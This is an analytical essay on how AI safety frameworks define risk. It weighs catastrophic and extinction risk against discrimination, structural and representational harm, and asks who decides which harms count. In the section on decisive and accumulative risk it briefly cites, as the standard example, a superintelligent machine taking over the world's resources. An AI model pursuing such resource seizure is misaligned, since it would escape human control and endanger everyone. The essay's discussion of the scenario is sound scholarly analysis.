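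When setting priorities, the size of a risk matters less than how much a given effort would reduce it. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left to live, they would lose 320 billion years of life to extinction, compared with 50,000 lost to the medical errors. Suppose the same money could either prevent all the medical errors or slightly reduce the probability of extinction. The two would save the same expected number of years if that probability fell by about one in 6.4 million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so people can agree that the risk is real and still disagree about where to spend the money. Counting the years that future generations would live makes the case for preventing extinction much stronger, and Bostrom's ranking depends heavily on those generations.

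The third premise is true of any single budget, though work on one risk can also help with another. Bengio thought new regulatory bodies would help with all AI risks, and that a destabilized democracy would be worse at dealing with existential risk. Tegmark thought society had the resources for both. Petty agreed that cooperation was necessary, but replied that companies had dismissed the people who warned them about existing harms.

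### Priority without exclusion

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that catastrophe should get all the effort. Suppose a company has ten analysts. The first analyst it assigns to catastrophic risk does 100 units of good, the second 50, the third 33, and so on, because the most useful work gets done first. The first analyst it assigns to discrimination does 30 units, the second 15, and the third 10.

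The company does the most good by assigning eight analysts to catastrophic risk and two to discrimination. Assigning all ten to catastrophic risk would make sense only if the first analyst there did at least ten times as much good as the first analyst on discrimination. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies wherever extra effort on a problem brings diminishing returns.

Unlike a framework that only gives catastrophe priority, one with a severity threshold requires no action on harms below it, even those that would be easy to prevent. The argument for priority doesn't justify that. Anyone defending a framework that leaves out discrimination altogether needs another argument, such as that some other institution will deal with it.

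### Severity, or whose harm it is

Before analysing the conference papers, Silva stated which results would count against the view that "catastrophe" and "bias" differ in whose harm they describe, not in severity. One was that research on race would grow at the mainstream conferences alongside safety research, and another was that papers would describe racial harm as a safety problem. Neither happened, but other explanations also fit those results:

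| What decides which harms count as catastrophic | A harm that would count | A harm that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm it is | One that threatens powerful people | An equally severe one that falls on a marginalized group |
| Size | Thousands of deaths in any group | A few deaths in any group |
| Novelty | A new kind of attack on a minority | An old kind of fraud that affects everyone |
| Irreversibility | A permanent loss | A loss that compensation can repair |
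| Gaps in the law | A danger that no authority covers | A wrong that courts already handle |

Some examples count against the idea that whether a framework covers a harm depends only on who is harmed. A new biological weapon that killed thousands of members of one minority would be severe enough for OpenAI's framework. OpenAI also removed political persuasion from its framework, though it can affect an entire electorate. NVIDIA and Cohere, which Silva treats as exceptions, include discrimination in theirs.

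The rival explanations also have exceptions. California's definition leaves out the deaths of 60 people who cannot afford insulin, although those deaths are as irreversible as any others. The definition does cover theft and extortion by an AI system, which have long been crimes, so gaps in the law cannot explain everything on the list. Novelty better explains OpenAI's framework, which explicitly requires it.

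For better evidence, researchers could ask the people who write safety frameworks to classify invented incidents that have the same number of deaths, cause and legal remedies, and differ only in who the victims are. If they called an incident catastrophic more often when the victims were wealthy or white, that would support Silva's claim. If the victims' identity made no difference but novelty did, that would count against it, at least for the people surveyed. Records of how companies chose their thresholds would also help.

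If published papers on filters that wrongly block users in general count as safety research, while papers on filters that wrongly block speakers of African American English count as ethics, severity would be a poor explanation for the difference.

A severity threshold based on the number of deaths protects large groups better than small ones, even if nobody intends it to. If the threshold is thousands of deaths, a people with 900 members could all die without reaching it, while a large nation would reach it by losing a tiny fraction of its population.

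Silva also claims that anti-Blackness is itself catastrophic because it served to justify slavery and colonialism. This is an argument about severity, since Silva counts together a long pattern of harm that someone applying a framework would assess as many separate decisions. But most of that history happened before AI, so a developer would not include it when estimating the risk a new model adds.

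### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) offers a way to include harm that builds up within existential risk by distinguishing two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or irreversible decline. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that pursues its goal by taking over the world's resources. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

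Ord's use of "catastrophe" excludes the second route, because he reserves the word for "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that are bad in sum. But Kasirzadeh's accumulative route also ends with a trigger, one that would have done far less damage to a healthy society.

Suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units, so a shock of 30 does no lasting harm. After 80 smaller disruptions have each used up one unit, only 20 are left, and the same shock of 30 is too much. The argument depends on damage accumulating faster than society can repair it.

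Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance is widespread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause economic crashes and riots. People no longer trust one another or their governments enough to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

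One objection to the accumulative route is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is now far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since much of what it disrupted has recovered. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one, and calls for computer simulations to test it. For now, it is a possible mechanism with no estimate of how likely it is.

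The theory includes some unequal harm in its account of universal risk, since its scenario lists discriminatory profiling as a form of rights infringement. Kasirzadeh notes, however, that not all social risks have existential implications. Profiling seems to contribute little to the outcome in this scenario, because the power grids would still fail and the markets would still crash without it.

If a framework covered discrimination only because it could lead to collapse, a group that could start riots or stop the trains would get more attention than one too small or too frightened to protest. A discriminatory system that kept a country orderly for a century might not count at all. Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that social harms matter only for this reason, and the paper is about causes rather than what makes harm bad. But the critics want discrimination to count because of what it does to its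 victims.

Kasirzadeh's practical proposal is more useful to them. It combines central oversight of the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. A health regulator in this network could detect the 10,000 medical errors, which would be worth doing even if no collapse followed.

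### A division of labour

A simpler reason to leave discrimination out of safety frameworks is that other institutions can deal with it. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction, wants different names for preventing AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks use it to make fair loans. He argues that these are different problems and that people think about them better separately.

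Albergotti compares AI safety to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm. That agency would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs and reduce carbon emissions. Albergotti also worries that adding politically divisive subjects such as bias to AI safety would make it harder to win support for work on biological weapons.

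Some people who care most about existing harms also have reasons to keep the two apart. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, fears that treating these harms as safety problems would reduce them to a routine of audits and reports, and leave nobody questioning the surveillance and weak labour power that make AI profitable. Chen draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of the Truman administration, which promised to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence" by white mobs. In Murakawa's view, this promise made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate and turned reformers towards modernizing the police. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a debate among many competing voices rather than two opposing sides, and the partial agreement between Chen and Yudkowsky is an example.

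Albergotti's comparison with workplace safety supports limiting the subjects AI safety covers, but not setting a high severity threshold. Workplace safety rules protect even a single worker from an unguarded machine. An AI safety agency designed the same way could leave discrimination to others and still act on medical errors that kill one patient at a time.

Existing law can also help people whose cases would never reach a catastrophe threshold. Rolling Stone India reports that Detroit faced three lawsuits over wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. One was from Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours after a false match. A court can hear such a case even if there is just one victim, but only after the harm has happened and if the victim learns enough to sue.

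Other victims have less chance of a remedy. In Los Angeles, a system for allocating housing to homeless people used a "vulnerability index" and rejected an older Black woman known by the pseudonym Mellow. She appealed several times without success, and got a new review only after confronting a city official at a public event.

The main objection to this division of labour is that both jobs draw on the same attention, money and enforcement. The same company may pay for both its safety team and its ethics team, and the same small group of legislators may write both laws. Rolling Stone India reports that Twitter's ethics team disappeared after Elon Musk bought the company, and Albergotti reports that Google moved 90% of one of its ethics groups into its trust and safety team. These examples show that companies can cut back the work that a narrow safety framework leaves to others, though neither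 shows that the money went to work on catastrophic risk.

People also disagree about where the division came from. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that AI safety had always included a broad range of harms and that the British AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. If Nelson is right, the people who want a narrow definition are the ones proposing a change.

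A division of labour is easiest to defend if the institutions share what they learn. In the benefits case, the developer may have test results that would help the agency or a discrimination regulator find the unequal errors. A law could require the developer to share those results without changing any catastrophe threshold.

### The human rights test of severity

Human rights standards for businesses also put the worst harms first, but they don't exclude the rest. Under the United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies should address all the harm they do to human rights. If they cannot do everything at once, they should start with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreparable.

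Shift's *Pillar 2* reproduces the official commentary, which judges severity by "scale, scope and irremediable character". An official guide, the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains these as how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and any limits on restoring them to a situation at least as good as before. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it can do this. The test gives the following results:

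| | Gravity | People affected | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits refusals | Loss of income, sometimes of a home | 40,000 | Partly |
| Plant accident | Death | 100 | No |
| Medical errors | Death | 10,000 | No |
| Human extinction | Death | Everyone | No |

Extinction ranks first. The medical errors probably rank above the plant accident, even though they happen one at a time, because they kill a hundred times as many people. It is less clear how to rank the benefits refusals against the plant accident, since the guide has no formula for weighing 40,000 lost incomes against 100 deaths.

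The three factors don't measure unequal harm by themselves. The entries in the table would be the same if the agency refused 40,000 people at random. Distribution matters elsewhere in the human rights standards. Discrimination is itself a rights violation, and the guide lists systematic discrimination among gross abuses, alongside genocide, slavery and torture. Under the standards, companies should also make a particular effort to check whether their responses work for people from vulnerable or marginalized groups.

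The guide gives severity more weight than probability, which suits people worried about extinction. Taken literally, this rule would rank a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction above every harm already happening. The guide avoids this result by allowing probability to affect the ranking in some circumstances.

A ranking also has weaknesses that a threshold doesn't. The *Guiding Principles* judge severity relative to the company's other effects on human rights, so every company has a most severe harm, even if all its harms are minor. They set no level of harm at which a developer must stop training a model, and they are not legally binding by themselves.

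A framework could combine the two methods by using a fixed threshold for drastic decisions, such as halting development, and a ranking for everything below it. The 40,000 refusals would not stop a release under such a framework, but the developer would have to put them on its list and explain what it was doing about them.

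## Harms that do not fit a definition by probability and severity

To rank harms or set a threshold, an assessor has to be able to say how bad each harm is and usually how likely it is. Some critics think certain harms can't be described in those terms, whatever groups, weights or limits the assessor chooses. If they are right, a better specification won't help and the general definition of risk has to change.

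Four kinds of harm are the hardest to fit into a definition by probability and severity, and the benefits agency can illustrate all of them. The first is harm that has already happened, such as the 40,000 wrongful refusals. The second is a lasting pattern of harm that no single decision created, and the refusals may be part of one. The third is demeaning treatment. If the system also summarized each application and tended to describe minority applicants as dishonest, it would demean them even when it approved their claims. The fourth is the violation of people's rights, which the refusals may involve however much the system helps everyone else.

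### Harm that has already happened

AI systems already discriminate, so calling discrimination a risk can sound like a way of doubting it.

Expected harm can be calculated even when a harm is certain. If the agency is sure to cause another $400 million in losses next year, the probability is 1 and the expected harm is $400 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200 billion disaster, on the scale of OpenAI's threshold, has an expected harm of $200 million, which is half as much. The expected-value definition therefore gives more weight to the harm that is already happening. Frontier frameworks leave the refusals out because a severity threshold takes no account of how certain a harm is.

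ISO's definition is more restrictive. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a loss that everyone knows about is not a risk. However, the agency would rarely know exactly how many more people it would refuse, so some uncertainty would usually remain.

None of these definitions covers harm that has already happened. If the agency switches the system off tonight, the expected future harm falls to zero, but 40,000 people are still owed $400 million. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm from AI. Prevention comes before the harm. Recourse stops a harm in progress, for example when a caseworker overrides the system. Repair corrects the harm, as when the agency pays the missing money, and reparation compensates for what correction can't undo, such as an eviction. The paper also points out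 that different companies may have supplied the data, the model and the software, so each can easily leave the remedy to the others.

A risk assessment helps mainly with prevention, so victims of past harm need rules about compensation. Fire regulations, for example, don't determine who pays for a house that has burned down, and nobody concludes from this that "fire risk" needs a new definition.

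Fry raises the opposite problem, that the probability and impact of some AI harms are too uncertain to calculate. This is a fair warning against false precision, but it applies at least as much to human extinction as to discrimination. In the benefits case, the agency has a year of records to count.

### Harm with no single event behind it

Structural harm comes from lasting social arrangements, so an analyst may have no event to assign a probability to. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) describes structural inequality as systematic, institutional and durable. In the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's example, a single act of discrimination against someone with green eyes is unfair but not structural, because no settled system of laws, markets and habits ranks green-eyed people below everyone else.

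Some structural harm is hard to see only because assessors look at one decision-maker at a time. Suppose 10,000 people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer rejects half of them. If the employers judge independently, about ten people get no offer. If they all use the same AI model and it gives each applicant the same verdict everywhere, 5,000 people get no offer. There are 50,000 rejections either way, and no employer would notice a difference in its own records.

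Hopkins and colleagues call this uniformity homogenization and list it among the harms that shared AI systems can add. An assessor who studied the whole job market could estimate how likely a person is to be shut out of it and how severe the harm would be. That assessment would change the specification, as the Chester study did.

It is harder to say who caused a structural harm. Kong describes a study that attributed the pay gap between male and female Uber drivers to experience, speed and location, and concluded that neither the algorithm nor the customers were discriminating. The computer scientists Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan thought this defined discrimination too narrowly. Women may have less experience because harassment makes them leave the platform. They may drive more slowly because people judge women who drive fast more harshly than men who do, and they may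 avoid well-paid areas that are unsafe for them.

People can agree on the size of the gap and still disagree about how much of it to blame on Uber. Uber may have added nothing to the gap if the comparison is with a rival app in the same society, but its ordinary way of paying drivers passes on a large disadvantage if the comparison is with a society where nobody harasses women drivers. The general definition of risk doesn't specify which comparison to use. A regulator could choose one, or set blame aside and require a platform to narrow any large gap that it can narrow cheaply.

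In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) find structural harm in AI research. High scores on well-known benchmarks bring money and trust, and as models become more expensive, mainly rich labs can compete for those scores. Smaller labs lose influence over what the field studies. Users whom the tests rarely represent are also harmed. In an earlier analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, Kraft and two co-authors found that several contained too many questions about men and Western places.

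Branford and Kraft argue that these harms can arise from practices that are individually defensible. But two of their most vivid examples are hard to defend. Meta's team used different models for different benchmarks to improve Llama 4's results, and OpenAI did not disclose that it had funded a mathematics benchmark until it announced a model that did well on it. The paper makes a plausible conceptual case but does not estimate how much anyone has lost.

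### Young's objection to distribution

Much of this writing draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*. Young thought most theories of justice focused on how to divide a stock of goods, and so neglected the institutions that produce people's shares.

Several of the book's examples involve complaints that a fairer division would not resolve. People in a rural Massachusetts town opposed a hazardous waste plant because state law did not let them refuse it. When a major employer in an Ohio city announced a plant closing that would put half the city out of work, residents laughed at talk of compensation. They thought no private company should have the right to make that decision. Clerical workers who objected to typing meaningless numbers all day would have objected even at a salary of $30,000.

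A modified version of the benefits case shows the same thing. Suppose the agency corrects its system so that people in every group face the same 4% chance of a wrongful refusal, but still gives no reasons, hears no appeals and changes its rules without consulting anyone. Applicants would still have a serious complaint, and no measure of how refusals are distributed among groups would capture it. The term "distributional harm" therefore describes only part of what the critics object to.

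Young used two other concepts: oppression, which keeps people from developing their abilities and expressing their experience, and domination, which keeps them from taking part in decisions about their own lives. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, applies both to a society run on data. Kong quotes Naudts as saying that marginalized groups generally have no practical way to contest the choices made about them.

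One reply is that power can be distributed too. Young answered that power is a relationship between people rather than a thing they own. An applicant's right to appeal, for instance, consists largely of an official's duty to listen. That seems correct, but a researcher can still measure who can appeal and how often each group wins. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) accordingly keeps the language of distribution and derives fairness criteria for algorithms from theories such as egalitarianism. Young did not reject distribution either, and thought getting basic goods to people in severe need had to come first.

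Only part of this argument about justice bears on risk. An analyst could forecast how many people in the Ohio city would lose their jobs and how much this would harm them. A new definition of risk would not settle whether the company should have been free to decide alone, because that is a question about procedure.

### Demeaning representation

The false summaries of minority applicants' cases are an example of representational harm, which reinforces a group's low standing. In another example, translation programs have turned "She is a doctor" into Turkish, which uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", and then back into "He is a doctor". Kong follows the researcher Kate Crawford in separating representational harm from allocative harm, in which a system denies people something such as a loan or a job.

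When Kong's team asked language models from large South Korean companies for stories about an unsolved murder involving a Pakistani and a Canadian, the models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. Kong describes this research as exploratory and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

A group can also suffer by being left out. A 2022 study found that people who searched for "lesbian wedding" mostly saw heterosexual weddings. Airport body scanners require an agent to choose "female" or "male", and often raise an alarm for a nonbinary traveller whichever option the agent chooses.

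Kong argues that such outputs are wrong because they help to rank people as superior and inferior, when in a just society people would treat one another as equals. Distributive equality cannot explain this wrong, on Kong's account, because the problem isn't that a group receives less of something. Accuracy is not a defence either, because a program that draws every chief executive as a man strengthens the expectation that men should be in charge, even though most chief executives are men.

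An assessor could include demeaning outputs in a measure of risk. Testers can count how often a model produces them, and people from the group can say how bad each one is. Equal error rates across groups would not mean equal harm. Image-tagging software has labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. If it made the same mistake equally often with white people, the mistake would still be far worse for Black people, because racists have long used that comparison to deny their humanity. The assessor would have to rate the same output as more severe for some groups than for others. The general definition permits this, because a history of contempt makes people vulnerable in the same sense as poor health does.

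Severity also has to include more than distress. If only Canadians read the murder stories, no Pakistani is upset, but the readers may learn to suspect Pakistanis. There is no agreed scale for this loss of standing. Kong accepts that there may be no strict way to measure it and proposes a simpler test, in which any instance of stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or imposing a fixed identity shows that representational harm exists. This test can identify the harm, but it doesn't help a developer decide which of 50 examples to fix first.

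Kong's argument about why these outputs are wrong could be right without changing the definition of risk. Probability and severity don't explain why death is bad either. Assessors supply that judgment themselves, and they could supply Kong's judgment about equality in the same way.

### Rights that a benefit to others cannot offset

Adding up harms and benefits lets one person's gain cancel another person's loss. Suppose the agency's system also makes decisions faster, and this is worth $500 to each of the 960,000 people it correctly approves. Their combined gain of $480 million exceeds the $400 million that the other 40,000 lose, so judged by the total, the agency should keep the system. But if those 40,000 people had a legal right to the money, paying others sooner does not justify their loss.

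An agency can avoid this result by checking for rights violations before it adds anything up, and rejecting any system that fails. It then has to decide what counts as failing when the outcome is uncertain. Human caseworkers make mistakes too, so a ban on any chance of a wrongful refusal would leave no way to run the programme. If the agency accepts a chance of 1 in 10,000, it can expect 100 wrongful refusals among a million people, and each of the 100 has as good a claim as any of the original 40,000. A limit on probability therefore also needs a remedy, so that everyone the system wrongly refuses can get an explanation, an appeal and the money they were owed.

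Deliberate violations are simpler because nobody has to estimate whether they will happen, so a legislature can just ban them. Fry's account of the EU's AI Act lists several banned uses, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases from photographs scraped off the internet. Even these bans involve some weighing. For example, the police may not use live facial recognition to identify people in public, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

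The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), argues more broadly that treating AI harms as risks has drawbacks. Risk regulation works best on harms that officials can count. It tends to focus more on fixing a technology than on whether people should use it at all. It can make political choices look technical, and it usually does little to compensate the people a system has injured.

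Fry's history of the approach supports part of this, tracing its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers wanted lighter rules for industry and a way to focus officials' limited time on the worst dangers. Australia's financial regulator openly accepts that some failures are inevitable and tries to make them less likely. Accepting some failures is sensible when regulating insurance companies, but it is less satisfying to people whose rights are violated, even if such violations stay within an acceptable rate.

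Defenders of the AI Act can point to its bans and to two provisions added after the European Commission's first draft in 2021. One lets people complain to the authorities about a breach of the Act, and the other lets those affected by certain high-risk decisions demand an explanation. Neither guarantees compensation, though other laws may. Courts that enforce rights also weigh competing interests, because governments may place proportionate restrictions on many rights, including privacy.

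Kaminski's criticisms are good reasons to combine risk regulation with individual rights and liability. They are weaker reasons to redefine risk, because a new definition would not by itself give anyone a right to sue.

### Wynter and the figure of Man

Silva's objection is more fundamental than these four cases. If institutions misunderstand who counts as human, every list of harms they write will contain the same mistake. The argument comes from Wynter (2003), in *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, and in Silva's use of it the steps are roughly these:

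1. A society relies on some description of what a human being is.
2. The modern Western description fits one kind of person, the rational, white, bourgeois man. It defines him by contrast with Black and Indigenous people, whom colonizers treated as less than human.
3. Western institutions treat this figure, whom Wynter calls Man, as if he were the whole of humanity.
4. When they try to protect humanity, they therefore protect Man, and harm to other people registers as something less.
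5. AI safety is one of these institutions.

The conclusion is that harm to Black people counts as bias, while only harm that would also reach Man counts as catastrophe.

The fourth step is the weakest, because an institution can have a distorted picture of humanity and still use a rule that protects everyone. Under OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, a Black victim counts the same as a white one. Silva could reply that the distortion comes earlier, when someone decides to count deaths and leave out wrongful arrests or lost benefits. This is a good reply, but it is an objection to the choice of harms, which is part of the specification.

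Wynter still wants to protect humanity as a whole. Silva ends with a passage in which Wynter calls for the well-being of "the human species itself/ourselves". Wynter objects that one group has presented itself as all of humanity, and a more inclusive list of harms would answer at least part of that objection.

Tsantsoulas draws a more demanding lesson from Wynter in criticizing the philosopher Judith Butler, who bases a politics of liberation on the vulnerability that all people share. Tsantsoulas argues that this approach wrongly imagines an anonymous and equally vulnerable body. By the same reasoning, an assessor who counted everyone equally could still be picturing a standard victim. Estimating severity separately for each group would answer much of this objection, as it does for a pandemic that kills more people who live far from a good hospital.

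Wynter's argument may also apply too widely to explain what is wrong with AI safety in particular. Silva mentions that Birhane and colleagues used it in 2022 against AI ethics, which also has roots in Western philosophy. Those shared roots can't explain why most ethics papers in Silva's own sample mention harm to people while most safety papers don't.

The argument's main gap is that it offers no replacement for the current concept of risk. Silva leaves it to future research to work out what a robust assessment of anti-Blackness would involve. Until someone proposes a new concept, nobody can check whether it would lead to different decisions than a better-specified version of the current one.

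### The movement's origins

Silva combines this with a historical claim from a 2024 article by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They trace much of AI safety's intellectual background to overlapping movements they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. By Silva's account, Gebru and Torres connect the bundle to early twentieth-century eugenics, which ranked people by supposed intelligence. They also find a religious pattern in it, in which a technology powerful enough to create paradise could equally destroy the world. Silva infers that safety researchers' neglect of anti-Blackness is not accidental.

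Some of the links to eugenics are real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins don't determine whether it is sound. The eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination.

The bundle also groups people who disagree. A virologist can worry that AI will help someone design a plague without holding any of the seven views, and some effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets.

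Gebru and Torres could answer that origins matter when old assumptions still guide current decisions. For instance, if safety researchers defined intelligence in a way that ranked human groups, the history would help explain how that happened. But evidence that the old assumptions still guide decisions would have to come from what researchers do now.

The historical and conceptual claims don't depend on each other. A field founded last year by people with no connection to eugenics could still treat Western men as the standard human, and a field with an ugly history could have abandoned the ideas behind it.

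### The case for leaving systemic harm out

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) give the most careful argument against widening the definition of safety to cover all these harms. They work mainly in system safety, where engineers try to keep aircraft and nuclear plants from hurting people. These engineers traditionally count only physical harm to people, property and the environment.

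Fearnley and colleagues would add psychological harm. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already defines harm as physical or psychological, following evidence that social media could contribute to depression and eating disorders. In tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, popular chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of the prompts. The definition Fearnley and colleagues propose covers any emotional or mental suffering, even frustration, but a system would count as unsafe only if the risk was unacceptable.

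They exclude systemic harm, meaning damage to whole communities or social structures, for two reasons. First, its effects are slow, indirect and dependent on politics, culture and the economy, so engineers can't identify or estimate them with their usual methods. Second, if safety covers every bad outcome, it stops being a distinct subject. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun".

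The first reason is about methods, and it can be tested with one of their own, the bow-tie diagram. An engineer writes an unwanted event in the middle, its causes and the controls that might prevent it on the left, and its consequences and the controls that might limit them on the right. Fearnley and colleagues draw a diagram for toxic output from a chatbot, with insufficient monitoring among the causes, adversarial testing as a preventive control and psychological harm among the consequences.

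The same diagram works for the benefits case. The event is a wrongful refusal. Unrepresentative training data could cause it, and testing error rates by group could help prevent it. The consequences include unpaid rent, and a fast appeal would limit them. Yet Fearnley and colleagues list racial bias in access to social services among their examples of systemic harm. Their category therefore includes some harms that engineers can analyse and others, such as the erosion of democratic norms, that they probably can't.

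Psychological harm can be as hard for engineers to measure as systemic harm. Social media's effect on teenagers' mental health, for example, is slow and hard to separate from the effects of many other causes, and researchers still argue about its size. Environmental damage can be just as indirect, yet system safety has already expanded to include it.

Here is how the four hard cases fare under a better specification and under their proposal:

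| Kind of harm | Would a better specification capture it? | Would Fearnley and colleagues include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Already happening | Yes, for harm still to come; past harm needs a remedy | If it is physical or psychological |
| Structural | Partly, if assessors study the whole system and agree on a comparison | Not as such |
| Demeaning representation | Partly, but severity is hard to measure | If it causes suffering |
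| Violation of a right | Yes, as a limit that benefits cannot offset, with a remedy | If it causes suffering |

The proposal would cover more unequal harm than it may seem to. Fearnley and colleagues note that faulty AI systems have denied care to vulnerable families and led to wrongful arrests, and they suppose that the people affected suffered psychologically. By that reasoning, the 40,000 refusals would also count as a safety matter.

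But suffering is an unreliable measure of the wrong. If the agency secretly read applicants' private messages and none of them found out, it would violate their privacy without upsetting anyone. An applicant who had learned to expect unfair treatment might feel less distress at a refusal than one who had not, and so appear less harmed.

Fearnley and colleagues don't deny that such harms matter. They treat safe AI as one part of ethical AI, which also covers social, political and economic harm. This division is reasonable, especially for harms as diffuse as the decline of democratic norms. But it gives engineers little reason to leave the wrongful refusals out of safety work, because they can count them, trace their causes and reduce them with methods they already use.

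## Who decides what counts as a risk

Engineers can count wrongful refusals, but only if someone asks them to. In the benefits case, that would have to be the agency, the developer or a regulator, and nobody in charge of these would lose an income through a wrongful refusal. Some critics therefore care less about the formula than about who chooses it. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count and which harms matter.

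Wang describes "AI safety" as a boundary object, a term loose enough for different groups to work together without agreeing on what it means. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated discrimination as a safety problem, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. Wang points out that a model could pass a test based on one and fail a test based on the other. Eventually someone has to write a test, and whoever writes it decides what "safety" means for everyone else.

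### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements even when they only test hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

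Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a new AI model would give novices real help with a biological weapon. Let *D* be the cost of holding back a model that is in fact safe, and *M* the cost of releasing one that is dangerous. Holding the model back has the lower expected cost if:

Probability of danger > *D* / (*D* + *M*)

If *M* is nine times *D*, the limit is 10% and the company should release the model, but if *M* is 99 times *D*, the limit is 1% and it should not. Two people could therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about the release. The company and its customers bear most of *D*, while the people who might catch the disease bear most of *M*. A company that counted only its own costs would set the limit too high, even if its testers were honest.

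Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, argued in 1956 that scientists could stay out of this by reporting the 5% and leaving the decision to others. Rudner had already answered that reporting 5% means accepting another hypothesis, namely that the probability is 5%. In 2000 Heather Douglas showed that the problem starts earlier, when scientists classify their evidence. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Calling the borderline slides cancerous rather than harmless would favour public health over industry. AI testers face the same choice when they grade a half-useful answer about a pathogen.

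Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence a person demands but are not themselves evidence. Domino and Weedon argue that a seemingly objective risk reflects people's decisions about which dangers to name, measure and deal with. People do choose which harms to list and where to set the thresholds, but whether a particular model can help design a virus doesn't depend on how anyone describes the risk.

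### The exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's principle that everyone has a "prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk". Hansson would allow others to override this right only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving is the usual example, since each driver endangers other people but most people gain from a system that lets everyone drive.

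The principle gives a clear answer in the version of the benefits case where the AI system also speeds up correct decisions, which is worth $500 to each person it approves:

| Expected effect on one person | Member of the minority | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a faster decision | $350 | $494 |
| Loss from wrongful refusals | $3,000 | $111 |
| Net effect | −$2,650 | +$383 |

Across a million people, the system has a net benefit of $80 million. It is still unacceptable under Hansson's principle because members of the minority can expect to lose by it. Ethics committees reason similarly about clinical trials when they weigh volunteers' risks against the volunteers' own benefits.

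With Hélène Hermansson, Hansson turned this concern into a procedure in 2007. Their three-party model sorts people into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. One person can have two of these roles or all three. The model then asks seven questions, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, apply to small nuclear power plants. Here are possible answers for the release of a frontier AI model, taking two of its dangers separately:

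| Question | Engineered pandemic | Wrongful refusals of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| How much do exposed people benefit from the exposure? | Some gain a lot from AI, others almost nothing | Most applicants get faster decisions |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Doubtful: the company gains most, and people far from a good hospital risk most | No: the minority's risk is 30% |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | Partly, for example with vaccines | Yes, with back pay and quick appeals |
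| How far do exposed people decide? | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
| Do they have the relevant information? | Some, but full details could help attackers | Rarely: they may not know that the agency uses AI |
| Can some of them not be informed or included? | Yes, such as small children and people not yet born | Yes, such as some people with severe dementia |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | Yes, but is exposed too | Yes, and is not exposed |

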